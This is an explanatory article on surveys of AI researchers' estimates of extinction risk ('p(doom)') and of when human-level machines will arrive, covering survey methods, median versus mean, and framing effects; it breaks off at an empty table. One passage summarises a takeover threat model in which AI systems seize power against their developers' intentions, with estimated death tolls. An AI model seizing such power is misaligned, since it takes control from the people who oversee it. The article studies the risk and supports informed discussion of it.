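# What AI researchers and activists estimate about extinction risk and the arrival of human-level AI

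## What the surveys ask and how to read the answers

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe for humanity. The term began around 2009 as shorthand on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, and reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, started surveying AI researchers in 2016. Since then, it and other organisations have surveyed thousands of researchers, as well as forecasters and people who work on AI safety. They ask when machines will match humans (a forecast known in the field as a timeline) and how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad.

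Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 5% among published AI researchers in October 2023. A gathering of AI safety leaders in February 2026 gave a median of 25%. Some campaigners for a halt to the development of more powerful AI say over 90%. Part of the gap is real disagreement, but people often have different events or deadlines in mind. A group's figure also depends on who answered and on the method used to summarize their answers as one number.

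### Putting a number on something that has never happened

An estimate such as a 5% chance of extinction by AI is a subjective probability, a report of how strongly someone believes something, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 100% (certain). We can test a weather forecaster's estimates by checking whether it rained on about 30% of the days to which she gave a 30% chance of rain, but nobody has a record like this for extinction by AI. A person who says 5% should find extinction by AI about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of twenty. If the black ball would surprise them much less than extinction would, 5% is too high even as a description of their own opinion.

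Checking the opinion against the world is harder. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasters, recommends holding them accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, then setting a deadline and waiting. Harford notes in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a forecast that everyone will die.

Humanity's survival wouldn't do much to show whose estimate was better either. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. If one person says exactly 10% and another says 1%, the first gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving to 2036 and the second gives it 99%. Survival would then favour the lower estimate by 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind, and even a few more decades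 like that wouldn't settle the disagreement.

Stating a number is useful mainly because decisions depend on rough magnitudes, which words hide. Two people can agree that extinction is "possible" while one means 1% and the other 30%. Numbers are also needed to calculate the value of small reductions in risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, or a thousandth of everyone alive.

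Grace and colleagues say that no established method exists for making these forecasts well, so people combine weak ones: extrapolating trends, comparing similar events, using economic models, and consulting those who know the technology. AI researchers know the technology, but as far as anyone can tell they have no unusual skill at forecasting. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has himself given figures of 10–20%, telling CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

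Harford also complains that people make predictions for many reasons besides informing a decision, such as making conversation, getting attention or building a reputation. This complaint applies more to p(doom) figures traded on social media than to an anonymous survey, where a respondent gains no audience by naming a striking number. A survey still collects guesses rather than measurements, but it can show how a group's guesses are spread, which a collection of famous people's quotations cannot. Tetlock is also involved in a project that tries to get round the missing track record by forecasting smaller AI disasters, starting from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. The reasoning is that people can observe these disasters and may learn from them about the larger risks.

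### Median and mean

Suppose five people give their p(doom) as 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%. The median is the middle answer once they stand in order, so it is 5%. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people:

(1 + 2 + 5 + 10 + 62) / 5 = 80 / 5 = 16%

The five answers are invented, but their spread is realistic, because the AI researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Answers about extinction tend to cluster near zero, the lowest possible answer, while a minority are much higher, a pattern statisticians call skewed. In the example, the person who said 62% contributes 12.4 of the mean's 16 points, and the other four all gave less than 16%. If that person changed their answer to 92%, the mean would rise to 22% and the median would not change.

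Whether the median or the mean is better depends on what the reader wants to know. The median is the middle respondent's answer, so it suits a sentence beginning "the typical researcher thinks". But it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried respondents are. If the top two answers had been 90% and 95%, the median would still be 5%, even though two people in five expected disaster. The mean does reflect those answers, though it shouldn't be presented as what most respondents think. It is the probability a reader would reach by giving each of the five an equal chance of being right, which is a reasonable policy for someone with no idea whom to believe.

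Comparing one group's mean with another's median can mislead. *List of p(doom) values*, a ranking of estimates published by the campaign group PauseAI, gives a mean for machine learning researchers and labels it as such, with medians of 5–10% in a note underneath. But a reader who compared a 16% mean for AI researchers with the 25% median for safety leaders would conclude that the groups are fairly close, when their medians differ by a factor of five.

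### Which event

"Doom" has no agreed meaning. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction alone. Scribner reports that some people also include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. PauseAI uses a still broader definition, which can include a new biological weapon that kills a large part of the population.

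The most important distinction is between extinction, in which every human dies, and disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their future. Many writers regard disempowerment as nearly as bad. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) count both as existential risks, meaning threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential. They also include a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. They reserve "catastrophic" for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow an eventual recovery.

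Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents who expect humans to live on indefinitely under the rule of machines should include that future in their estimate, so a newspaper that reports the 5% as "a 5% chance that AI kills everyone" leaves out disempowerment. "Extinction-level outcome" is a fairer name for what the respondents were judging.

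AI takeover is a third event, and it overlaps with the other two. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines it as AI systems seizing effectively all power while acting against their developers' intentions. Power gained through deals with humans that the AI systems largely honour doesn't count, so humanity could in principle bargain away its power without a takeover. The notes put the chance of human extinction at about 25% if a takeover happens, with around half of the people alive at the time expected to die. Someone who accepts that 25% and thinks a takeover is 40% likely could truthfully give a p(doom) of 40% if they mean takeover, or 10% if they mean only extinction from takeover.

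### By when

Common time frames for risk estimates are the next ten years, by 2100, and "ever", but often the speaker doesn't give one. PauseAI warns that this makes the estimates on its own list difficult to compare. The main extinction question in the AI Impacts survey also has no deadline, though some respondents saw a version limited to the next 100 years.

Hubinger's estimate of "above 10%" covers a decade, while the safety leaders' 25% covers the period to 2100, so comparing them requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade, the chance of surviving the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 would be 0.9^7.4, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance of extinction. A 25% risk by 2100, spread evenly, comes to less than 4% a decade. Hubinger may well not believe that the risk stays level, though. Many people expect it to peak around the time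 AI overtakes humans and to fall if humanity survives, in which case a ten-year estimate and an end-of-century estimate could be nearly the same.

Deadlines also change in retelling. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but, a few lines later, restates it as a greater than 10% chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

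### On what condition

Some people estimate the probability of doom if somebody builds AI of a certain power. Others assume that no government steps in, and others give an unconditional probability, which covers every possible future. The unconditional probability equals the first kind of estimate multiplied by the probability that somebody builds such AI. If there is a 50% chance that anyone builds it this century, and a 20% chance of an extinction-level outcome if they do, the unconditional probability of such an outcome from AI is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Two people who agree on every detail may therefore quote different figures, because one gives the conditional 20% and the other the unconditional 10%.

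A p(doom) estimate can also include the hope of a pause. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, puts his at 40%, and according to a note beside the figure, the remaining 60% consists largely of "we can pause". If "largely" means 50 of those 60 points, then futures without a pause account for the other 50 points out of 100, and 40 of those 50 end in doom. His estimate for a world without a pause would therefore be 80%.

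In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) added such a condition to the AI Impacts extinction question. They told the audience at a Harvard book talk to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the talk, the median among the 89 people who completed both of the event's surveys was in the 40–60% range. The whole difference from the researchers' 5% shouldn't be attributed to the added condition. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they picked from ranges whereas the researchers typed in a number, and they answered more than two years later. Kestin and Soares mention all of these differences, but their study design can't separate the effects.

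The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel whose answers allow a cleaner comparison. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covering May and June 2026, the event is always a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Only the time horizon and the assumed speed of AI progress up to 2030 change. In the slow case AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work.

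| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same panel's answer is 125 times as large in one corner of the table as in the opposite corner. A pandemic that killed 15% of humanity and then ended would count as the event in question, but a permanent AI takeover that killed no one would not, so these percentages do not estimate the chance of an extinction-level outcome and are not directly comparable with figures that do.

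### Who is answering

Most of the figures come from four groups. Published AI authors have recent papers in the field's main conferences and journals. They know how the systems work, but most don't study catastrophic risk for a living. Forecasters make predictions across many subjects, and the best known are superforecasters, whom organisers select for accuracy on short-run questions. Safety specialists work professionally to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, usually because they already think the risk is serious. Activists campaign publicly to pause, stop or ban the development of more powerful AI.

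Many people belong to more than one group. Grace and colleagues thank some participants by name, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers to warn about the technology, and Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, so both count among the AI authors. Nate Soares, who co-authored the Harvard survey, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky also wrote the book discussed that evening. Organisers also sometimes put people in the wrong group. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) expresses doubts about the sample in a 2022 forecasting tournament because the organisers had invited at least one person as an AI expert who was not one.

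Experts also disagree about the probability, and a group's median can hide a range nearly as wide as the whole scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) starts from the contrast between Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher who puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks it is effectively zero.

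A survey's response rate is the share of the people it reached who answered it. If 900 of 1,000 emailed invitations arrive and 180 people reply, the response rate is 20%.

Non-response bias is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. Its size depends on how many people didn't answer and how much their views differ from those of the people who did. That difference is usually unknown because the survey has no answers from the first group.

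## When AI researchers expect human-level machines

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to outdo people at everything. The combined answers put the chance at 50% by 2047 when the question was about tasks, and by 2116 when it was about occupations. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap makes it hard to say what AI researchers expect, let alone whether they are right.

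### How the 2023 survey worked

The organisers collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 2,778 took part, about 15% of those the emails reached. The organisers described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that people's opinions about it would not affect whether they took part.

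According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers ran a pilot in which they offered $50 to about a thousand randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another thousand. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. They estimated that the questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes.

No respondent answered the whole survey. Software picked questions at random for each person, which produced 1,714 usable answers on tasks and 774 on occupations. Random assignment shortens a survey, and it also allows a fair comparison between two versions of a question. Two large groups drawn at random from the same pool should hold nearly the same views on average, so if they answer the two versions very differently, the versions must be responsible. Psychologists call a change in answers that comes from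 a question's wording or format, and not from its substance, a framing effect.

The question about tasks concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question about occupations concerned full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when someone could build machines to do the work of every occupation "better and more cheaply" than people. In both cases respondents were to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a robot surgeon counts from the day someone could build it, even if no hospital uses it. Both definitions are very demanding, and a machine that beat everybody at office work but couldn't repair a boiler would meet neither.

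### From three answers to one forecast

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half saw the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and filled in the number of years, a format Grace and colleagues call fixed probabilities. The other half saw the years (10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI) and filled in the probabilities, which is the fixed-years format.

Take an invented respondent who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Those three points leave open what she thinks about, say, 24 years from now, so the analysts draw a curve near them. They use the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. On such a curve, the probability that HLMI arrives within t years is

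F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

The value of k sets the shape of the curve, and θ stretches it along the time axis. Dividing by Γ(k) θ^k makes the total probability equal 1. A computer then searches for the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the three answers. For this respondent, the best values are about 1.58 for k and 15.7 years for θ, and the curve is within one percentage point of each of her answers. On this curve, the probability of HLMI by 2047, 24 years after the survey, is 59%.

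The last step is to average the curves, year by year. Suppose there are only two other respondents, whose curves give 6% and 85% by 2047:

(59% + 6% + 85%) / 3 = 50%

For these three people, 2047 is the year with a 50% chance of HLMI, although none of them holds that view.

Averaging the years directly doesn't work because some people answered "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years. A few such answers dominate the result, so the plain average of the years in which respondents gave FAOL a 50% chance is about 784,000 years from now.

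Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, repeated these steps for AI Impacts and found the gamma curve a poor choice. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points. This makes little difference for the invented respondent, but the fit was extremely poor for more than 15% of the real answers. One person had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. When Adamczewski substituted curves that pass through all three points exactly, the combined forecast and its headline dates hardly moved.

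### The forecasts, and how they moved

The 2023 survey repeated questions from surveys in 2016 and 2022, which allows a comparison over seven years.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved by one year. Over the next fourteen months or so, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved thirteen years earlier, and the year for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey's larger pool of venues doesn't explain the change. The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML, but the 2023 respondents who had published there gave nearly the same date for HLMI as those who hadn't, and the two groups differed by about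 six years on FAOL.

Forecasts for narrower achievements moved much less. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the average date moved one year earlier, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Most of the tasks were already less than ten years off, so their dates had less room to move. Still, a thirteen-year change in the forecast for human-level machines in little over a year suggests that the researchers did not hold the earlier date very firmly.

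The 2016 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive, which was the likely outcome under that forecast. The same will be true if HLMI does not arrive by 2027, which was also given a 10% chance.

### Why are tasks and occupations 69 years apart?

In all three surveys, the forecast date for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) came more than sixty years after the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This gap is puzzling because HLMI seems to imply FAOL, or at least that FAOL would soon follow. If unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they couldn't take over.

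Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't reflect a difference between two camps of researchers. If both questions describe the same event, the change in wording moved the answer by 69 years, nearly three times the number of years from 2023 to the HLMI date.

Grace and colleagues say that they don't know the cause, and they offer several candidates:

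- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a war or a ban on AI research would give FAOL a later date.
- Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking through hard cases may have made the whole goal look further away. (The most common type of answer was a job in computing or mathematics, the respondents' own line of work.)
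- People may think of an occupation as including physical work, and of a "task" as something done at a desk.
- They may have taken FAOL to mean that employers actually replace their workers, despite the instruction about adoption.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the last of these misreadings in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which the survey's wording rules out. If professional analysts read it that way, a researcher spending 16 minutes on the survey might too.

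The word "all" can't be the whole problem, either. In Grace and colleagues' chart, surgeons and AI researchers each reach a 50% chance of full automation later than HLMI reaches a 50% chance of arriving. Respondents apparently think about jobs differently from tasks even when asked about a single job.

Answers to an indirect question give some support to the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they entered it. If an area had covered half the distance in ten years, it would need another ten at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. The comparison is loose, though, because a single area covers much less than every task.

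Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two ways of asking the same question and combines them with equal weight. He also uses the median of the curves instead of the mean, which would change the result in the three-person example above from 50% to 59%.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
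| Both combined, median of exact curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His run of the original method puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, six years earlier than the published date.) The 2843 date is so late because some people think FAOL is extremely remote or impossible. Their curves stay near zero for centuries, which holds the mean down but not the median once these people are in the minority.

Adamczewski has moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement, but very low confidence that the resulting median of 2073 is a better answer than 2047. If many respondents misread the FAOL question, combining the two mixes their mistake into the result. His best argument for combining them is that writers given two headline numbers tend to report only one. He looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the HLMI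 date, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL date. A reader of those articles would learn that AI researchers expect human-level machines around 2047, but probably not that the same survey also produced a date of 2116.

### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The two answer formats produced another large framing effect, even though both groups had the same definition of HLMI. Among people who filled in years, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, 17 years away, while among those who filled in probabilities the date was 2057, 34 years away.

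The effect appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. When the question was how many years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20. When it was how likely HLMI is within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same tendency. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally to get the published date of 2047.

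That compromise is better than choosing one format, but it doesn't solve the problem. If asking for a year instead of a probability doubles the waiting time, many respondents probably have no settled forecast and form one when asked. The shift to earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 is more reliable, because both surveys used both formats. Even the longer of the 2023 results, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

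### How much the respondents disagree

The narrow band around the combined curve in these papers' charts shows how precisely the survey estimates the average, not the range of expert opinion. With 1,714 answers, that estimate is quite precise, however much the respondents disagree.

AI researchers disagree widely about when human-level machines will arrive. Among respondents who gave years for HLMI, 15% thought it had even odds of arriving within 7 years, by 2030, and another 15% thought it would take at least 50 years to reach even odds. Adamczewski suggests reporting the middle half of opinion alongside the combined forecast. On his combined question about automation by 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1% and a quarter gave more than 60%. On full automation of labour by 2100, answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, so an average would describe few researchers' views.

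Some of this spread comes from the framing effects, because respondents saw different questions. Their backgrounds account for a little more. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Years in the field and number of citations made no significant difference.

The researchers may not realise how much their forecasts differ. Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will arrive. Of those asked, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

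### Surveys before 2016

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom spent 2012 and 2013 putting a similar question to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. Their median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040.

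Comparing Müller and Bostrom's median with the 2061 of the 2016 survey misleadingly suggests that experts lost confidence over a few years in which AI was improving quickly. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a lower bar than the 2016 survey's, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom's median also leaves out anyone who ticked "never". The mean of the same answers was 2081.

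The result also depends on who replied. Attendees of the conferences on general intelligence, a group committed to building it, supplied 72 of the 170 replies and gave a median of 2040. The most-cited authors, who are closer to the population that Grace and colleagues later surveyed, gave a median of 2050.

Opinion in the field was once much more sceptical. Müller and Bostrom reprint a poll of 123 people at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. In that poll, 41% said it would be more than 50 years before machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

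Müller and Bostrom also warn that predictions tend to place human-level AI about 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. Their own result of about 27 years fits this pattern, as does the 2023 figure of 24. But the 2016 forecast was 45 years ahead and the 2022 forecast was 37, so the later surveys don't simply repeat the pattern.

### Checking the milestones against events

It is too early to judge the HLMI forecast, but the 2023 survey also covered 39 narrower milestones, and some of those forecasts can already be checked. Each respondent estimated when four of the milestones would become feasible, meaning that a laboratory with ample resources "could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. For 33 of the 39, the combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance of feasibility within ten years. The table below lists the six milestones expected to take longest and four for which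 AI Impacts reported earlier dates.

| Milestone | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments, from scratch | by 2028 |
| Download and fine-tune an open-source language model | by 2028 |
| Produce a song that passes for a new one by a given artist | by 2028 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | about 2030 |
| Replicate a published machine-learning study | 2035 |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 2035 |
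| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 |
| Carry out and write up a machine-learning study | 2042 |
| Prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2050 |

The survey's examples for the last row were the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo, described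 in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and these also finished without errors.

That is 24 years ahead of the date in the table. The milestone requires the AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge describes himself as working with Claude, so the proof doesn't strictly satisfy the wording. But the test is whether a leading laboratory could build such a system within a year, and a model that has proved the Riemann hypothesis alongside one mathematician can't be far from passing it. It seems fair to call the milestone met or very nearly met.

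It is harder to tell whether the milestone on new theorems, forecast for 2045, has been met. A machine must routinely prove publishable results and also think up the theorems, and a single proof of a conjecture from 1859 can't show that. Among the earliest milestones in the table are the payment website and the fine-tuning task, both forecast by 2028. Coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision) already do the kind of work these two require. Rubinstein used one such agent to run his checks on the 175,187 files of the Riemann proof.

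One early success doesn't refute a probability forecast, since a 50% chance by 2050 allows for some chance by 2026. The order of events is more informative. Respondents expected a machine to write a bestseller about 20 years before it solved a famous problem in mathematics, but the Riemann hypothesis was solved four years before the bestseller was expected. They seem to have judged how hard mathematics would be for machines by how hard it is for people.

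The researchers' earlier record was better. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey and judged the forecasts, on the whole, "just right". AI had begun to write high-school essays but could not yet fold laundry or win at the video game Angry Birds. Progress had been faster than expected in writing and programming, and slower in games and robotics.

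That unevenness limits what the Riemann proof implies about HLMI. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the last one they master, and a proof in number theory doesn't directly help a robot wire a house. It could help indirectly if machines that are good at mathematics and programming take over AI research and speed up everything else. Respondents to the 2023 survey rated the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought it about as likely as not to be broadly correct.

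## How likely AI researchers think extinction is

Most of the AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey thought human-level machines were more likely to be good for humanity than bad. Most also gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome about as bad as human extinction. Grace and colleagues asked them four questions about this risk. The median answer was 5% for three questions and 10% for the fourth, but the answers were less consistent in other respects.

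### The four questions

All respondents received the first question and had to answer it to continue. They were told to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to assign probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. These were "extremely good" (such as a surge in human flourishing), mostly good, neutral, mostly bad, and "extremely bad" (such as human extinction).

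At the end of the survey, each person also received, at random, one of three questions about an extinction-level outcome (extinction or comparably severe disempowerment). AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, gives the wording:

- **Any cause:** the probability of "future AI advances" causing such an outcome.
- **Loss of control:** the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it.
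- **100 years:** the any-cause question with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad impact of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction-level outcome, any cause | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction-level outcome, loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction-level outcome, 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

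The 655 answers in the bottom row don't mean that three-quarters of respondents refused to answer, since each person saw only one of the last three questions. Together the three versions drew 2,637 answers, from 95% of everyone who took part. (In one place Grace and colleagues describe the last column as the share who gave more than 10%. That can't be right for the loss-of-control question, because its median is 10% and no more than half of a group can answer above its median.)

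Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is true of the medians but not of the means. The mean probability of an extinction-level outcome was about 16.6% across all 2,637 answers, but nearly the same people had earlier given extremely bad outcomes a mean probability of 9%. If anything, the 9% should be the higher figure, because extinction is only one example of an extremely bad outcome. Respondents to the earlier question were also told to assume HLMI would exist, and an AI catastrophe is presumably less likely if it is never built.

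The format may explain the difference. In the first question, someone who would put extinction at 50% when thinking only about extinction has just 50 points left for the four other outcomes, and seeing those outcomes listed may remind them how much else could happen. The order may matter too, since about half of the respondents had worked through a list of worrying AI scenarios before the extinction question. The survey can't separate these explanations. A writer could report "the average AI researcher's p(doom)" as 9% or about 16%, depending on which question they use.

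### Why did the narrower question get the higher answer?

Advances in AI could lead to an extinction-level outcome through loss of control, or in other ways, such as a government or terrorist group using AI to build a terrible weapon. The loss-of-control question therefore describes a narrower event than the any-cause question, and that event can't be more probable. Yet the median answer to the loss-of-control question was twice as high, and the mean was 3.2 percentage points higher.

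Chance is unlikely to explain the 3.2-point gap in means. If both groups had the same underlying average, a gap at least that large would appear less than 1% of the time, given how widely the answers vary. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10% and means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

The medians exaggerate the difference because respondents favor round numbers. On the any-cause question, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more and the median, the survey's best-known figure, was 5%, so at most about 3% of the answers can lie between 5% and 10%. If another 4% of respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have been 10%.

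A real difference remains, though, and it resembles the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. People judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, and extinction through "inability to control" AI is easier to picture than extinction from "future AI advances". Some people may also have misread the question about control as how likely extinction would be if humans lost control, in which case a higher answer would make sense.

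Other parts of the survey suggest that the wording is responsible, rather than a special fear of losing control. Of eleven traits that at least some leading AI systems might have in 2043, "take actions to attain power" was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups to make things like engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, and this scenario ranked above a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

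The answers are too inconsistent to support an argument that AI Impacts makes about the headline figure. The argument is that if one random group puts the risk within 100 years at 5% or more, and another gives at least 5% to a more specific danger, then researchers as a whole think the risk from all causes over all time is at least 5%. By the same reasoning, the loss-of-control answers imply a median of at least 10% for all causes, but the people asked about all causes gave a median of 5%.

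Answers to the 100-year question were more consistent. Their mean was slightly lower than the any-cause mean, as it should be, and comparing the two suggests that respondents place nearly nine-tenths of the risk within the next century. The any-cause question's lack of a deadline therefore seems to matter less than one might fear.

The organisers had reason to expect this inconsistency, because *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, found framing effects in all of its prediction questions. Asking about extinction in several ways at least showed that the answers depended on the wording, which a single question would have hidden.

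### Many of the worried respondents are optimists

On the five-way question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of all respondents who held both views:

0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 33%

In total, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. So more than half of these respondents also think that AI will probably do more good than harm. The invented respondent above, who answered 10, 40, 25, 20 and 5, is one of them. She gives good outcomes a 50% chance and bad ones a 25% chance, including 5% for something like extinction.

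Among respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely than good, 59% also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Overall, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

The answers also vary widely. One respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 25%. On the any-cause question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, which would be consistent with a range from 1% to 20%. If so, a quarter of the researchers put the risk of an extinction-level outcome at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more.

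When Kestin and Soares asked the Harvard audience their adapted version of the question, the mean answer was 50.5%, in the same range as the median. The question therefore doesn't always produce a wide gap between mean and median, as it did among the researchers.

The researchers' backgrounds explain little of the variation in their estimates. The median probability of an extinction-level outcome was 5% among researchers in both universities and industry. It was also 5% among those who earned their first degree in Europe or North America, but 10% among those who earned it in Asia. Seniority made little difference on the five-way question. Of those with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

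### From 2016 to 2023

The median for extremely bad outcomes, which is the number newspapers quote, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but researchers' opinions clearly changed in other ways. The median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. Estimates for moderately bad outcomes may have risen somewhat. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives 10% as the 2016 figure for a bad outcome, and in 2023 the median for "on balance bad" was 15% among both university and industry researchers. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

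The means changed between the last two surveys, but only on one of the questions:

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
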